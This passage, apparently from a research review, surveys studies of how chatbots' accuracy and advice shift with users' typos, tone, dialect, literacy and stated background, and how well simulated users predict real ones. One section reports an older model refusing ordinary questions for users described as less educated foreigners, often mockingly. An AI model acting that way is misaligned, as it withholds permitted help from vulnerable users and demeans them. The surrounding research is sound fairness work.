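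The researchers then instructed the models to keep the medical content constant and adapt only the language. On the scale for missing content, Claude improved by 0.18 points and Qwen by 0.13, while GPT-5.4 barely changed and DeepSeek became slightly worse. Claude's gain was larger than the effect of low-literacy wording, so a developer's instructions can matter more than how the user writes. But the gain is an average over all wordings, and does not show that the gap between wordings narrowed.

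### Typos, hesitation and changed medical advice

A less detailed answer may still give the right advice. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the advice itself changes when a patient's message is written differently. The study used just over 200 patient messages, some from a Reddit forum and some from model-written summaries of cancer patients. The researchers altered each message in nine ways, including adding typos, extra spaces, hesitant language or "colourful" (more dramatic or emotional) language. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then replied, and the researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

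A model's advice sometimes changes when it answers the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted that background rate. Typos changed the advice about managing at home in an extra 7.0% of cases, hesitant language in 9.8% and colourful language in 12.9%. Not all of these changes made the advice worse, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. But the models more often told patients to stay at home when clinicians thought they needed care. This error became 1.8 percentage points more common with typos, 2.3 with hesitant language and 5.9 with colourful language.

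In a separate test with about 1,300 written cases, the models had to name the diagnosis, in some settings after a simulated conversation with the patient. In those conversations, typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, extra exclamation marks by 7.6, and swapping the patient's gender, in cases where gender should not matter, by 7.4. Similar drops from such different changes suggest that these models were sensitive to almost any alteration, which is also how Gourabathina and colleagues interpret the results. People who misspell words were worse off, but apparently not because of anything specific to misspelling.

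Doctors might also react to a change of tone, so it makes sense to compare models with them. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged many of the same cases as five models, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the messages used colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

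The rewriting could have changed the medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions. Averaged over the four kinds of change, which covered gender as well as tone, the physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point. GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, a smaller drop than in the first analysis. Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, and MedGemma-27B, a medical model that was less accurate to begin with, lost only 1.3.

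In the 2025 study, altered messages led to too little care. In the 2026 study, most models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and altered messages often increased it. The effect of bad writing therefore depends on the model and is not always undertreatment. Unnecessary care can be harmful too, because a trip to a clinic can cost someone a day's pay.

These results look very different from the 0.2-point gap for GPT-5.4-mini on exam questions. Part of the difference is probably because both studies by Gourabathina and colleagues used older models. The task also matters, because tone has less room to affect a model's choice among written options than its judgment of how serious a patient's condition is.

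### Dialect

Unlike random spelling mistakes, a dialect has its own grammar, idioms and conventions. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents ReDial, a benchmark that tests models on African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which about 80% of African Americans speak. The researchers hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other AAVE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that they kept the essential information. FABLE and Prompt Privilege instead used models to generate their variants.

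Averaged over all the models, the share of problems solved fell 6.8 points, from 59.7% in standard English to 52.9% in AAVE. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5% to 81.0% and GPT-4o from 83.2% to 71.6%. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's drop came from the planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step, the planning gap shrank to 10 points. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, lost only 2.6 points overall.

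To find out why, Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard English problems until the text was as unpredictable to the models as the AAVE versions. The larger models they checked still did worse on AAVE, so unpredictability doesn't fully explain the gap. Inserting AAVE grammar by rule also lowered performance less than human rewriting did. Some of the difficulty seems to come from idiom. For example, one annotator wrote "wrap it up" where the original said to encode an answer. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general remark and missed the instruction to use that name.

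Lin and colleagues also asked models to rephrase each problem in standard English before solving it. This improved accuracy on both dialects, but accuracy on the AAVE versions was still lower than on the standard versions without rephrasing. It also made the replies longer and more expensive. A model that misunderstands an idiom will presumably also mistranslate it, so automatic rewriting is least reliable for the users whose wording the model handles worst.

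The gap has outlasted the models of 2024. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran a modified ReDial on GPT-5.5 and on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, and found that every family still did worse in AAVE. Yang also tested a common explanation, which blames the way models split text into chunks before processing it, since a spelling like "buildin'" breaks into more pieces than "building". Yang made nine smaller models read letter by letter instead. The gap in accuracy widened in five of them and narrowed in four, so the cause lies mostly in what the models learned in training. (Reward models show dialect effects too.)

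In dialect studies, translating a text between dialects may change its meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which had models label the sentiment of posts, translates each post from African American English into standard English and back, and keeps only those where the model gives the original and the back-translated version the same label. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of the remaining posts got a different label in standard English. An assistant that misreads a speaker's tone may also misjudge how urgent a request is, although labelling sentiment isn't the same as helping someone.

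### Telling the model who is asking

The other kind of controlled test keeps the question the same and changes the description of the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, but it tested models from 2024, namely GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B. One biography described a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, another Jimmy from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and a third Alexei from a Russian village, who writes in broken English. The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

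On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English than when no biography was given. On SciQ, GPT-4's drops in accuracy were too small to be significant. The biggest drops came when a user had both less education and poor English.

To isolate education, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same language. The percentages of correct answers on SciQ were:

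| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

The biography made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography, and nearly as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so the irrelevant text itself probably hurt its performance. Only Claude's performance clearly varied with the user, dropping 26 points for the less educated Iranian.

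That figure depends heavily on the particular biography. In another of the paper's experiments, which described less educated Iranians in different words, Claude scored about 80% for them on the same questions, compared with 83% to 85% for less educated Chinese users and about 92% for less educated Americans. Among highly educated users, country made little difference to GPT-4 or Llama 3, but Claude did worse for Iranians on both sets of questions and, on TruthfulQA, better for Chinese users than with no biography.

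Claude also declined to choose an answer for 10.9% of the questions when the user was foreign and less educated, compared with 3.61% when it was given no biography. The rate was 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners, so neither trait alone had this effect. Claude refused to tell one less educated foreign user when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle, but answered the same question for others. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and under 1% of those to educated users.

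Some of these replies look more like confusion about who was speaking than contempt for the user. Asked about investing, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It seems to have treated the biography as a character to play and answered as badly as it thought that character would. A real user would still have received a useless and insulting reply, but fixing this confusion would require a different remedy from fixing contempt. The biographies make the confusion more likely because they are caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people describe their village when introducing themselves to a chatbot.

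These results are best read as a record of how older models behaved. In the MIRA study, the closest check on newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never refused a health question, however the user phrased it. But MIRA varied only the wording and gave no biographies, so a description of the user may still affect the answers. Rerunning the earlier tests on current models would be worthwhile because many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, and these notes can give the model something like a biography even if the user hasn't just typed one.

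### The facts that every version keeps

All of these tests try to keep the facts the same in every version of a request. For the vomiting patient, a researcher might compare "I have diabetes, I have missed my insulin because I am not eating, and I have been vomiting since last night" with "got a sugar problem, didnt take my shot cos im not eating, been throwing up since last nite". A good current model would probably detect the danger in both. But the patient's actual opening message mentioned neither diabetes nor insulin, so it would have failed the checks that make these tests fair. In ReDial, for instance, annotators had to correct any rewrite that lost essential information.

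The tests therefore measure how much a difference in wording disadvantages some users when all of them provide the same information. That disadvantage seems to be small for recent models on exam questions, modest on health questions, and larger for AAVE and for some older models. We can infer little from these results about users like the barrister with the broken boiler, whose wording was not the problem. The results probably also understate the disadvantage of people with low literacy, if they also leave out more information. In a trial with members of the public, even people who had just read the relevant facts left some of them out when they described a medical problem to a chatbot.

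A controlled test could also vary what the user leaves out, by removing one fact at a time from a complete request and recording whether the model asks for it. For the test to resemble real use, the researcher would have to know which facts people omit. A model told to imitate a person with low literacy may make realistic spelling mistakes but still include facts that a real user might omit, such as taking insulin.

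## Trials with people, and how well simulated users predict them

Giving people a medical problem and a chatbot, then reading what they type, can show which facts they leave out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial run from the University of Oxford.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the possible conditions for each scenario. Participants read a scenario and imagined being the patient, for instance a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They had to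 choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the conditions as right if at least one was on the doctors' list.

Some participants had GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to consult. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Most participants did two scenarios, so each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full text of every scenario directly to the models, with no person involved. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage, as a percentage of cases:

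| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| The participant, in the final answer | at most 34.5 | at most 34.5 | at most 34.5 |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario and in about 69% when a participant described it. Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group, which did not use them, did better at 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

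The differences were smaller for the course of action. The models alone chose the right one in 56.3% of cases, and participants did so in about 43%, with or without a chatbot. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Going to the right place matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and the chatbots had no detectable effect on that choice. Participants also had less to gain from the chatbots here, because one who always copied the model's choice would still have been wrong in more than 40% of cases.

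### What participants left out

The models had the same medical knowledge in both conditions, so the drop from 95% to 69% must have happened in the conversation, as participants described the scenario to the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, but the other nine never did. Nine in 30, or 30%, is roughly enough to account for the whole drop, but with so few transcripts the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

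One participant with the gallstones scenario had just read where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, but told Command R+ none of these facts, which could have pointed to gallstones. The researchers had deliberately put irrelevant details into every scenario, so participants had to work out what mattered, much as the vomiting patient had to work out whether to mention insulin.

Two participants described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o and got opposite advice. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. That detail matters because a sudden start distinguishes this kind of bleed from most other headaches. The problem is therefore better described as missing information than as inconsistent treatment of very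 similar messages, which is how Bean and colleagues present it. GPT-4o should still have done better, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which is an emergency too, and asking how the headache began would have revealed the sudden start.

In other transcripts, the participant was not at fault. Two chatbots focused on one term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two more started with correct suggestions but added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. Several participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invites an answer about stress.

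The trial removed two difficulties that real users have. The scenarios described symptoms in ordinary language that participants could reuse, so wording was rarely a problem, and two on-screen questions told them what to find out. A person who has to notice their own symptoms and find words for them would probably leave out more. On the other hand, participants earned £2.25 and were not ill, so they had less reason to be thorough than someone in pain. A real patient can also answer questions about things a written scenario doesn't mention.

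### What participants did not take up

The second drop, from 69% to at most 34.5%, was larger. Participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when the chatbot had mentioned it. They probably adopted the chatbot's relevant suggestions less than half the time, because some who named a relevant condition may have thought of it themselves.

The chatbots' advice was mixed, so people were not simply ignoring good advice. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were on the list. Someone who picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The researchers had measured the fourth difficulty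 from the vomiting patient's case, being unable to judge the answer. Two participants seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner instead, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The two losses are probably connected. A model that hasn't been told whether a headache came on suddenly has to allow for several explanations, and the user then has to choose among them. If it asked, it could give the user fewer to choose from. Some users can also correct a conversation themselves. One participant with the kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and steered it back to a correct conclusion. Another deliberately held back some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

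The models' exam scores did not predict any of these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, which is also the source of the exam questions that Jin and colleagues reworded. For several combinations of model and scenario, the model answered over 80% of the matching exam questions correctly, while under 20% of the answers from participants who consulted it were correct.

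### Trials with newer systems

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they used are now far behind the best ones. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem in the trial, since the older models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given all the facts. A newer model would help mainly if it were better at getting the facts from people, or at presenting its conclusions so that people could act on them.

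Some evidence suggests that people like being asked questions before they get an answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with a total of 163 people, who brought their own health questions. The researchers built a chatbot that asks about the person's circumstances before answering, and compared it with an ordinary one in a randomised study where participants did not know which was which. Participants rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns. People in the studies valued these questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. But these ratings don't measure whether the advice was right, and the Oxford participants' trouble telling good suggestions from bad is a reason not to use ratings as a substitute for checking the advice.

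In a study published in The Lancet in October 2026, a chatbot took patients' medical histories. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to it up to five days before their appointments. Its suggested diagnoses matched the eventual one in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation live. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six.

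This arrangement addresses both losses in the Oxford trial. The chatbot decides what to ask about, and a doctor who receives the transcript decides what to make of its suggestions. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who consult a chatbot alone. It also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether a paper questionnaire would have worked as well. It took place at one hospital, and Google's parent company funded it.

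A Chinese trial comparing DeepSeek with a search engine is a closer counterpart to the Oxford trial. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, participants guess once before they get any help, which the Oxford participants did not do. Researchers can then see whether a chatbot leads people to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

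### A business adviser in Kenya

The ability to judge advice also seems to have decided who gained from it in a trial outside medicine. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 Kenyan owners of businesses such as farms and car washes from May to November 2023. They gave a random half access to a GPT-4 adviser. Participants used the adviser through WhatsApp, and 80% of them had never tried generative AI, according to the researchers' account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

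The researchers could not detect an average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15%. An earlier version of the paper, a Harvard Business School working paper, put the loss at about 8%. The evidence for a difference between the two groups, estimated at over 0.20 standard deviations, is stronger than the evidence for either group's result alone.

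Otis and colleagues found that neither the questions owners asked nor the advice they received seemed to explain the gap between struggling and stronger owners. The two groups differed in which pieces of advice they acted on. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026) attributes this to judgment, saying that weaker performers followed generic or misleading advice because they could not filter it out. That is plausible, but a struggling owner may also have less money to spare when a reasonable idea fails, or may be desperate enough to try a risky one.

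Similar questions can also mean that both groups left out the same things. An adviser that knows nothing about a shop has to give general advice, such as cutting prices to attract customers. An owner who knows her margins can see that this would ruin her and ignores it, but one who doesn't may cut her prices. If this happened in Kenya, the stronger owners were making up for missing information after the advice arrived. A few questions from the adviser about costs and customers would then have helped the weaker owners most, though the trial did not test this.

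### When novices gain most

Studies of AI at work have often found the reverse, with the least skilled people gaining most. The best-known, *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

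The assistant read these agents' conversations with customers and suggested what to type next, so the agents did not have to ask for anything. They could use, change or ignore each suggestion. New agents who didn't know which details mattered got suggestions anyway, because the details were already in the chat. Customers still had to explain their problems, but they explained them to a person who could ask questions.

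The trials give mixed support to the idea that novices do well when a tool doesn't depend on their own requests. The first loss in the Oxford trial fits this idea, since the models did much better with the full scenario than with participants' descriptions of it. The Kenyan trial fits less well, because differences in the owners' questions did not explain who gained and who lost. The two workplaces also differed in other ways that could matter as much. Customer-support agents handle the same kinds of problem repeatedly, and their assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents. Agents also usually find out within minutes if a suggestion about a software fault was bad, because the customer writes back that it hasn't worked. The effects of a bad pricing suggestion can take months to show up in a business's accounts, and by then the owner may blame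 something else.

The February 2024 draft of the Kenyan paper by Otis and colleagues draws a related contrast between the open-ended problems of running a business and the well-defined writing tasks on which generative AI had already improved people's performance. Researchers who set a writing task usually state in the assignment what the text has to achieve, so participants can paste the assignment into the chatbot without having to specify the request themselves.

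There are at least three possible reasons why novices gain in some settings: the tool gets its information from somewhere other than the novice, its advice fits the job closely, and mistakes are noticed quickly. To separate the first reason from the other two, an experimenter could give two groups of new customer-support agents the same assistant, but let it read the chat for only one group. The other group would have to describe the customer's problem to it. If most of the benefit disappeared for that group, the first reason would explain most of the gain.

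### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Trials with people are slow. The Oxford researchers needed nearly eight weeks to collect their data and had to replace 98 participants because of a technical fault. A team that wants to compare twenty versions of an assistant in a few days can't do this, so it will often use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user in a test or in training. Tests can use fixed scripts instead, but a script can't respond to what the assistant says. Developers also use simulated users to train assistants to ask questions, so the quality of the simulation affects how the finished assistant behaves.

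After the main trial, Bean and colleagues repeated it with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in lay terms, keep its messages short and not invent anything. The simulated patient then consulted the same three models and answered the same two questions. They ran every combination of scenario and model ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

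The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with about a third for people, and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, compared with 43% for people. Their choices were also oddly uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, so the ten runs were a little like repeated answers from one patient.

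Simulated patients not only overestimated people's results but also poorly predicted which scenarios people would struggle with. For the course of action, where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, depending on the model, compared with 10 if the prediction were perfect. The margins of error were nearly as large as these figures or larger. The all-or-nothing scores would have weakened this relationship somewhat even if simulated patients had ranked the scenarios correctly. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. A developer who used the simulation to find the scenarios that most needed work would have learned almost nothing about where people had trouble.

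Part of the reason is probably that a model playing a user cannot discard its medical knowledge. GPT-4o may write "my head really hurts" in character, but it was trained on a great deal of text about brain bleeds. This affects which facts it passes on and which of the chatbot's suggestions it accepts, the two points where the human participants lost most.

### Simulated customers

Two larger comparisons use τ-bench, a standard customer-service test in which an AI agent must help a customer of a shop or an airline by looking up and changing database records while following the company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

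The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. The transcripts suggest that simulated customers are easier to help, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues call them an "easy mode" for the agent. A human customer might write that she needs help with a return and give her first name, whereas a simulated one tends to supply a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. People wrote very short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%. They were also more likely to complain when something went wrong.

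The same study also casts doubt on how such tests measure success. An automatic check compares the final state of the database with the expected one. Among conversations that failed this check, customers considered 70.6% successful. Among those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The disagreement is partly due to flaws in the check, which accepts only one outcome and has some wrong answers. But customers cannot see the database, so someone whose refund has gone to the wrong card may leave the conversation happy. Neither the check nor the customer's opinion is therefore a reliable measure of whether the customer got what they wanted.

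### Dialect, age and country

Simulated users might still represent some groups fairly well and others poorly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Each group had about 40 people, except for AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, who numbered 22. Each participant attempted four of 18 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

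The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty according to how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user, from never to always. At each level, they measured the gap between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with simulated users, then averaged the gaps. A larger average gap means that simulated users are worse predictors of the agent's success with that group of people.

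| Group | Success rate (%) | Average gap from simulated users (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference in success between the two American dialect groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. The gap was widest among the oldest participants, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from the group of 22. The differences between countries were not significant.

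Because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level, the agent's success rate with simulated users averages 50% across the 18 tasks. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have estimated the agent's success rate almost exactly for speakers of Standard American English, but overestimated it by about 11 points for AAVE speakers.

I would be more cautious about the column of gaps, because in groups this small even a perfect simulation would show a gap of several points by chance. I would not read much into the difference between Kenya's 15.6 and Nigeria's 17.6.

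Some of the gap at the extremes is also unavoidable, because people could not do worse than simulated users on tasks where simulated users always failed. People in the United States succeeded in 30.8% of those tasks, which may reflect bad luck in the five simulated runs as much as greater skill among people.

The study compares people rather than wordings, so it can't show that dialect itself caused the lower success rate. The result agrees with ReDial, in which models solved fewer problems when AAVE speakers had rewritten them. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item or address, in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English, as one would expect if information was getting lost between the customer and the agent.

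Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to decide who was responsible. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of failures and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24.5% and the user in 62.2%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes in carrying out clear requests, and would see too few of the misunderstandings and half-followed instructions that cause most failures with people. An assistant that is supposed to do what its user wants could also prevent some of the failures blamed on the user. If a customer forgets to mention one of two items she wants to return, an agent that asks whether there is anything else can still get it right.

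### Making simulated users more realistic

Using a stronger model to play the user doesn't solve the problem. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when the newer Sonnet 4.5 did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored all 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people overall, and found that more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

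Four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored even worse. The agent did succeed less often with these than with people, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues think this was because the simulators could not keep to the task; one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

Instructions to simulated users have mixed effects. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, telling them to be less polite brought them closer to some of the groups they had represented worst. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a fuller description of how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and it became a worse predictor of the agent's success. The experiment had only 50 tasks, and a better description might work.

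Simulated users can also be based on records of real users. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which people worked on maths problems or wrote documents with an AI assistant and then rated the assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues note that simulators given a profile of the user matched people's ratings more closely. The developers of KMed-31B, a medical model released in November 2026, based their simulated members of the public on patterns from 10,965 real health conversations. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), each simulated user also has a set level of disclosure, which controls how much the first message reveals. The user reveals the rest later, some of it only when the assistant asks.

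Simulated users who hold facts back are a much better test of whether an assistant asks questions. But they can usually supply a missing fact, correctly and in full, as soon as the assistant asks. In terms of the maize example, *q*, the probability that the farmer can answer the question, is close to 1. An assistant that practises on such users gains nothing by asking the plain question about stripes instead of the technical one about chlorosis, because both get a perfect answer. It also never meets a person who guesses to avoid looking foolish, or one who stops replying after the third question.

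The usual checks would not catch this. *ProMed* (2025), which trains medical models to ask questions, uses a simulated patient that by default answers from a complete list of the facts. The researchers validated it by reviewing 50 sample interactions by hand and confirming that the answers were coherent, relevant and factually grounded. But real patients are often vague, wander off the subject and misremember what they took and when, so a less realistic simulated patient can score higher on such a check.

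A better check compares simulated users with the kind of people they are meant to represent, but the published comparisons cover a narrow range of people. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* described themselves as at least proficient in English. Most of them, and everyone in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, came from Prolific, a website where people read instructions and fill in forms for money. People who find reading hard are unlikely to sign up. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulated users and a smaller set with people, covering easy and hard tasks in each domain, and then reporting whether the main conclusions still hold. For an assistant meant for people with low literacy or aphasia, the trials with people would have to include them, and researchers would probably need to recruit through adult-education classes or speech therapists instead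 of a website.

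## Conversation logs: how people phrase requests to deployed chatbots

Conversation logs record what people typed and what the chatbot replied. The people in them brought their own problems, whereas in a trial such as the Oxford one, the researcher supplies the problem. Logs show what people ask about, how they word it, and sometimes what they left out.

Logs are worse than trials in most other ways. The people in them chose to use a chatbot, and in many studies also chose to share their records. Unlike controlled tests, logs don't hold the task fixed. They usually end before anyone knows whether the advice worked, and users rarely comment on it. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of ChatGPT conversations. Only 19% of the political conversations contained any reaction to an answer, and users asked for evidence in 0.22%. A researcher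 who assumed that users who didn't react were satisfied would count many misled users as successes.

### Prompts from richer and poorer users

Most logs don't record the user's income or education. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) therefore used Prolific to survey 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States, and collected 6,482 prompts by asking for each person's last ten prompts to a chatbot. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing, where steps 1 to 3 were classed as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle class and 8 to 10 as upper class.

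Lower-class participants wrote the longest prompts, averaging 27.0 words, compared with 22.3 for the middle class and 18.4 for the upper class. This may not hold for people who find writing hard, since few of them are likely to be on Prolific. The researchers suggest that upper-class participants need fewer words because they have wider vocabularies, but they found no significant difference in the variety of words each class used. Upper-class prompts were slightly more abstract. Lower-class participants greeted or thanked the chatbot more often (in 6.3% of prompts, against 4.3%), but that difference wasn't significant.

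The classes differed more clearly in what they used chatbots for. Middle- and upper-class participants more often wanted help with writing, coding and data analysis, while lower-class participants more often used them for brainstorming, general knowledge and casual conversation. People in every class asked about money, but a typical lower-class prompt was "What is the best way to reduce my debt", while a typical upper-class one was "how long should I invest for?"

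Neither question includes the facts needed for a good answer. A lower-class participant asked for a covering letter for a "restauraunt job" without mentioning the applicant's experience, and an upper-class participant did the same when asking for one for a communication manager. These are only examples, but they suggest that people of any class leave out important information. A generic answer may still harm the person in debt more, because they have less money to lose.

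The study did not measure the quality of the replies, so it can't show whether anyone got worse help. Bassignana and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have had a chatbot invent their prompts.

### Simple prompts and simple answers

Anthropic, which makes Claude, can analyse the replies as well as the prompts. For its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) used a million conversations from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of education a person would need to understand each user's prompts and Claude's responses. The averages for prompts and responses were strongly correlated across 117 countries (0.925) and 50 US states (0.928). The report concludes that Claude can give sophisticated responses but "tends to do so only when users input sophisticated prompts".

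This could mean that people who write simply get answers they can read, which would be good, or that they get thinner answers than they would have got by asking the same thing in more educated language. The correlation is consistent with both, and it would also appear if users' phrasing had no effect on Claude's replies. In Anthropic's data, prompts and responses about software both take about 13.8 years of education to understand, and those about managing everyday life take 9.1 to 9.4. If Claude always replied at the typical level for the subject, a country where 80% of conversations were about software and the rest about everyday life would average about 12.9 years for both prompts and responses. A country where only 30% were about software would average about 10.6. Across many such countries, the correlation would be close to perfect.

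Anthropic's data don't suggest that simple prompts make Claude much less likely to succeed. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded in 70% of tasks whose prompts needed less than a high-school education and 66% of those at college level. But simple prompts tend to come with easier tasks, which could hide such an effect. Claude also can't tell from a transcript what the user forgot to mention. If the vomiting patient had received only advice about sips of fluid and bland food, Claude might well have rated the conversation a success.

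Better evidence comes from the MIRA experiment, in which low-literacy wording made answers to the same questions slightly less complete. Differences in tasks are therefore most likely the main reason for Anthropic's correlation, with smaller contributions from chatbots matching their answers to the user and from a slight penalty for low-literacy wording that can't be detected in the country averages.

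### Knowing the subject

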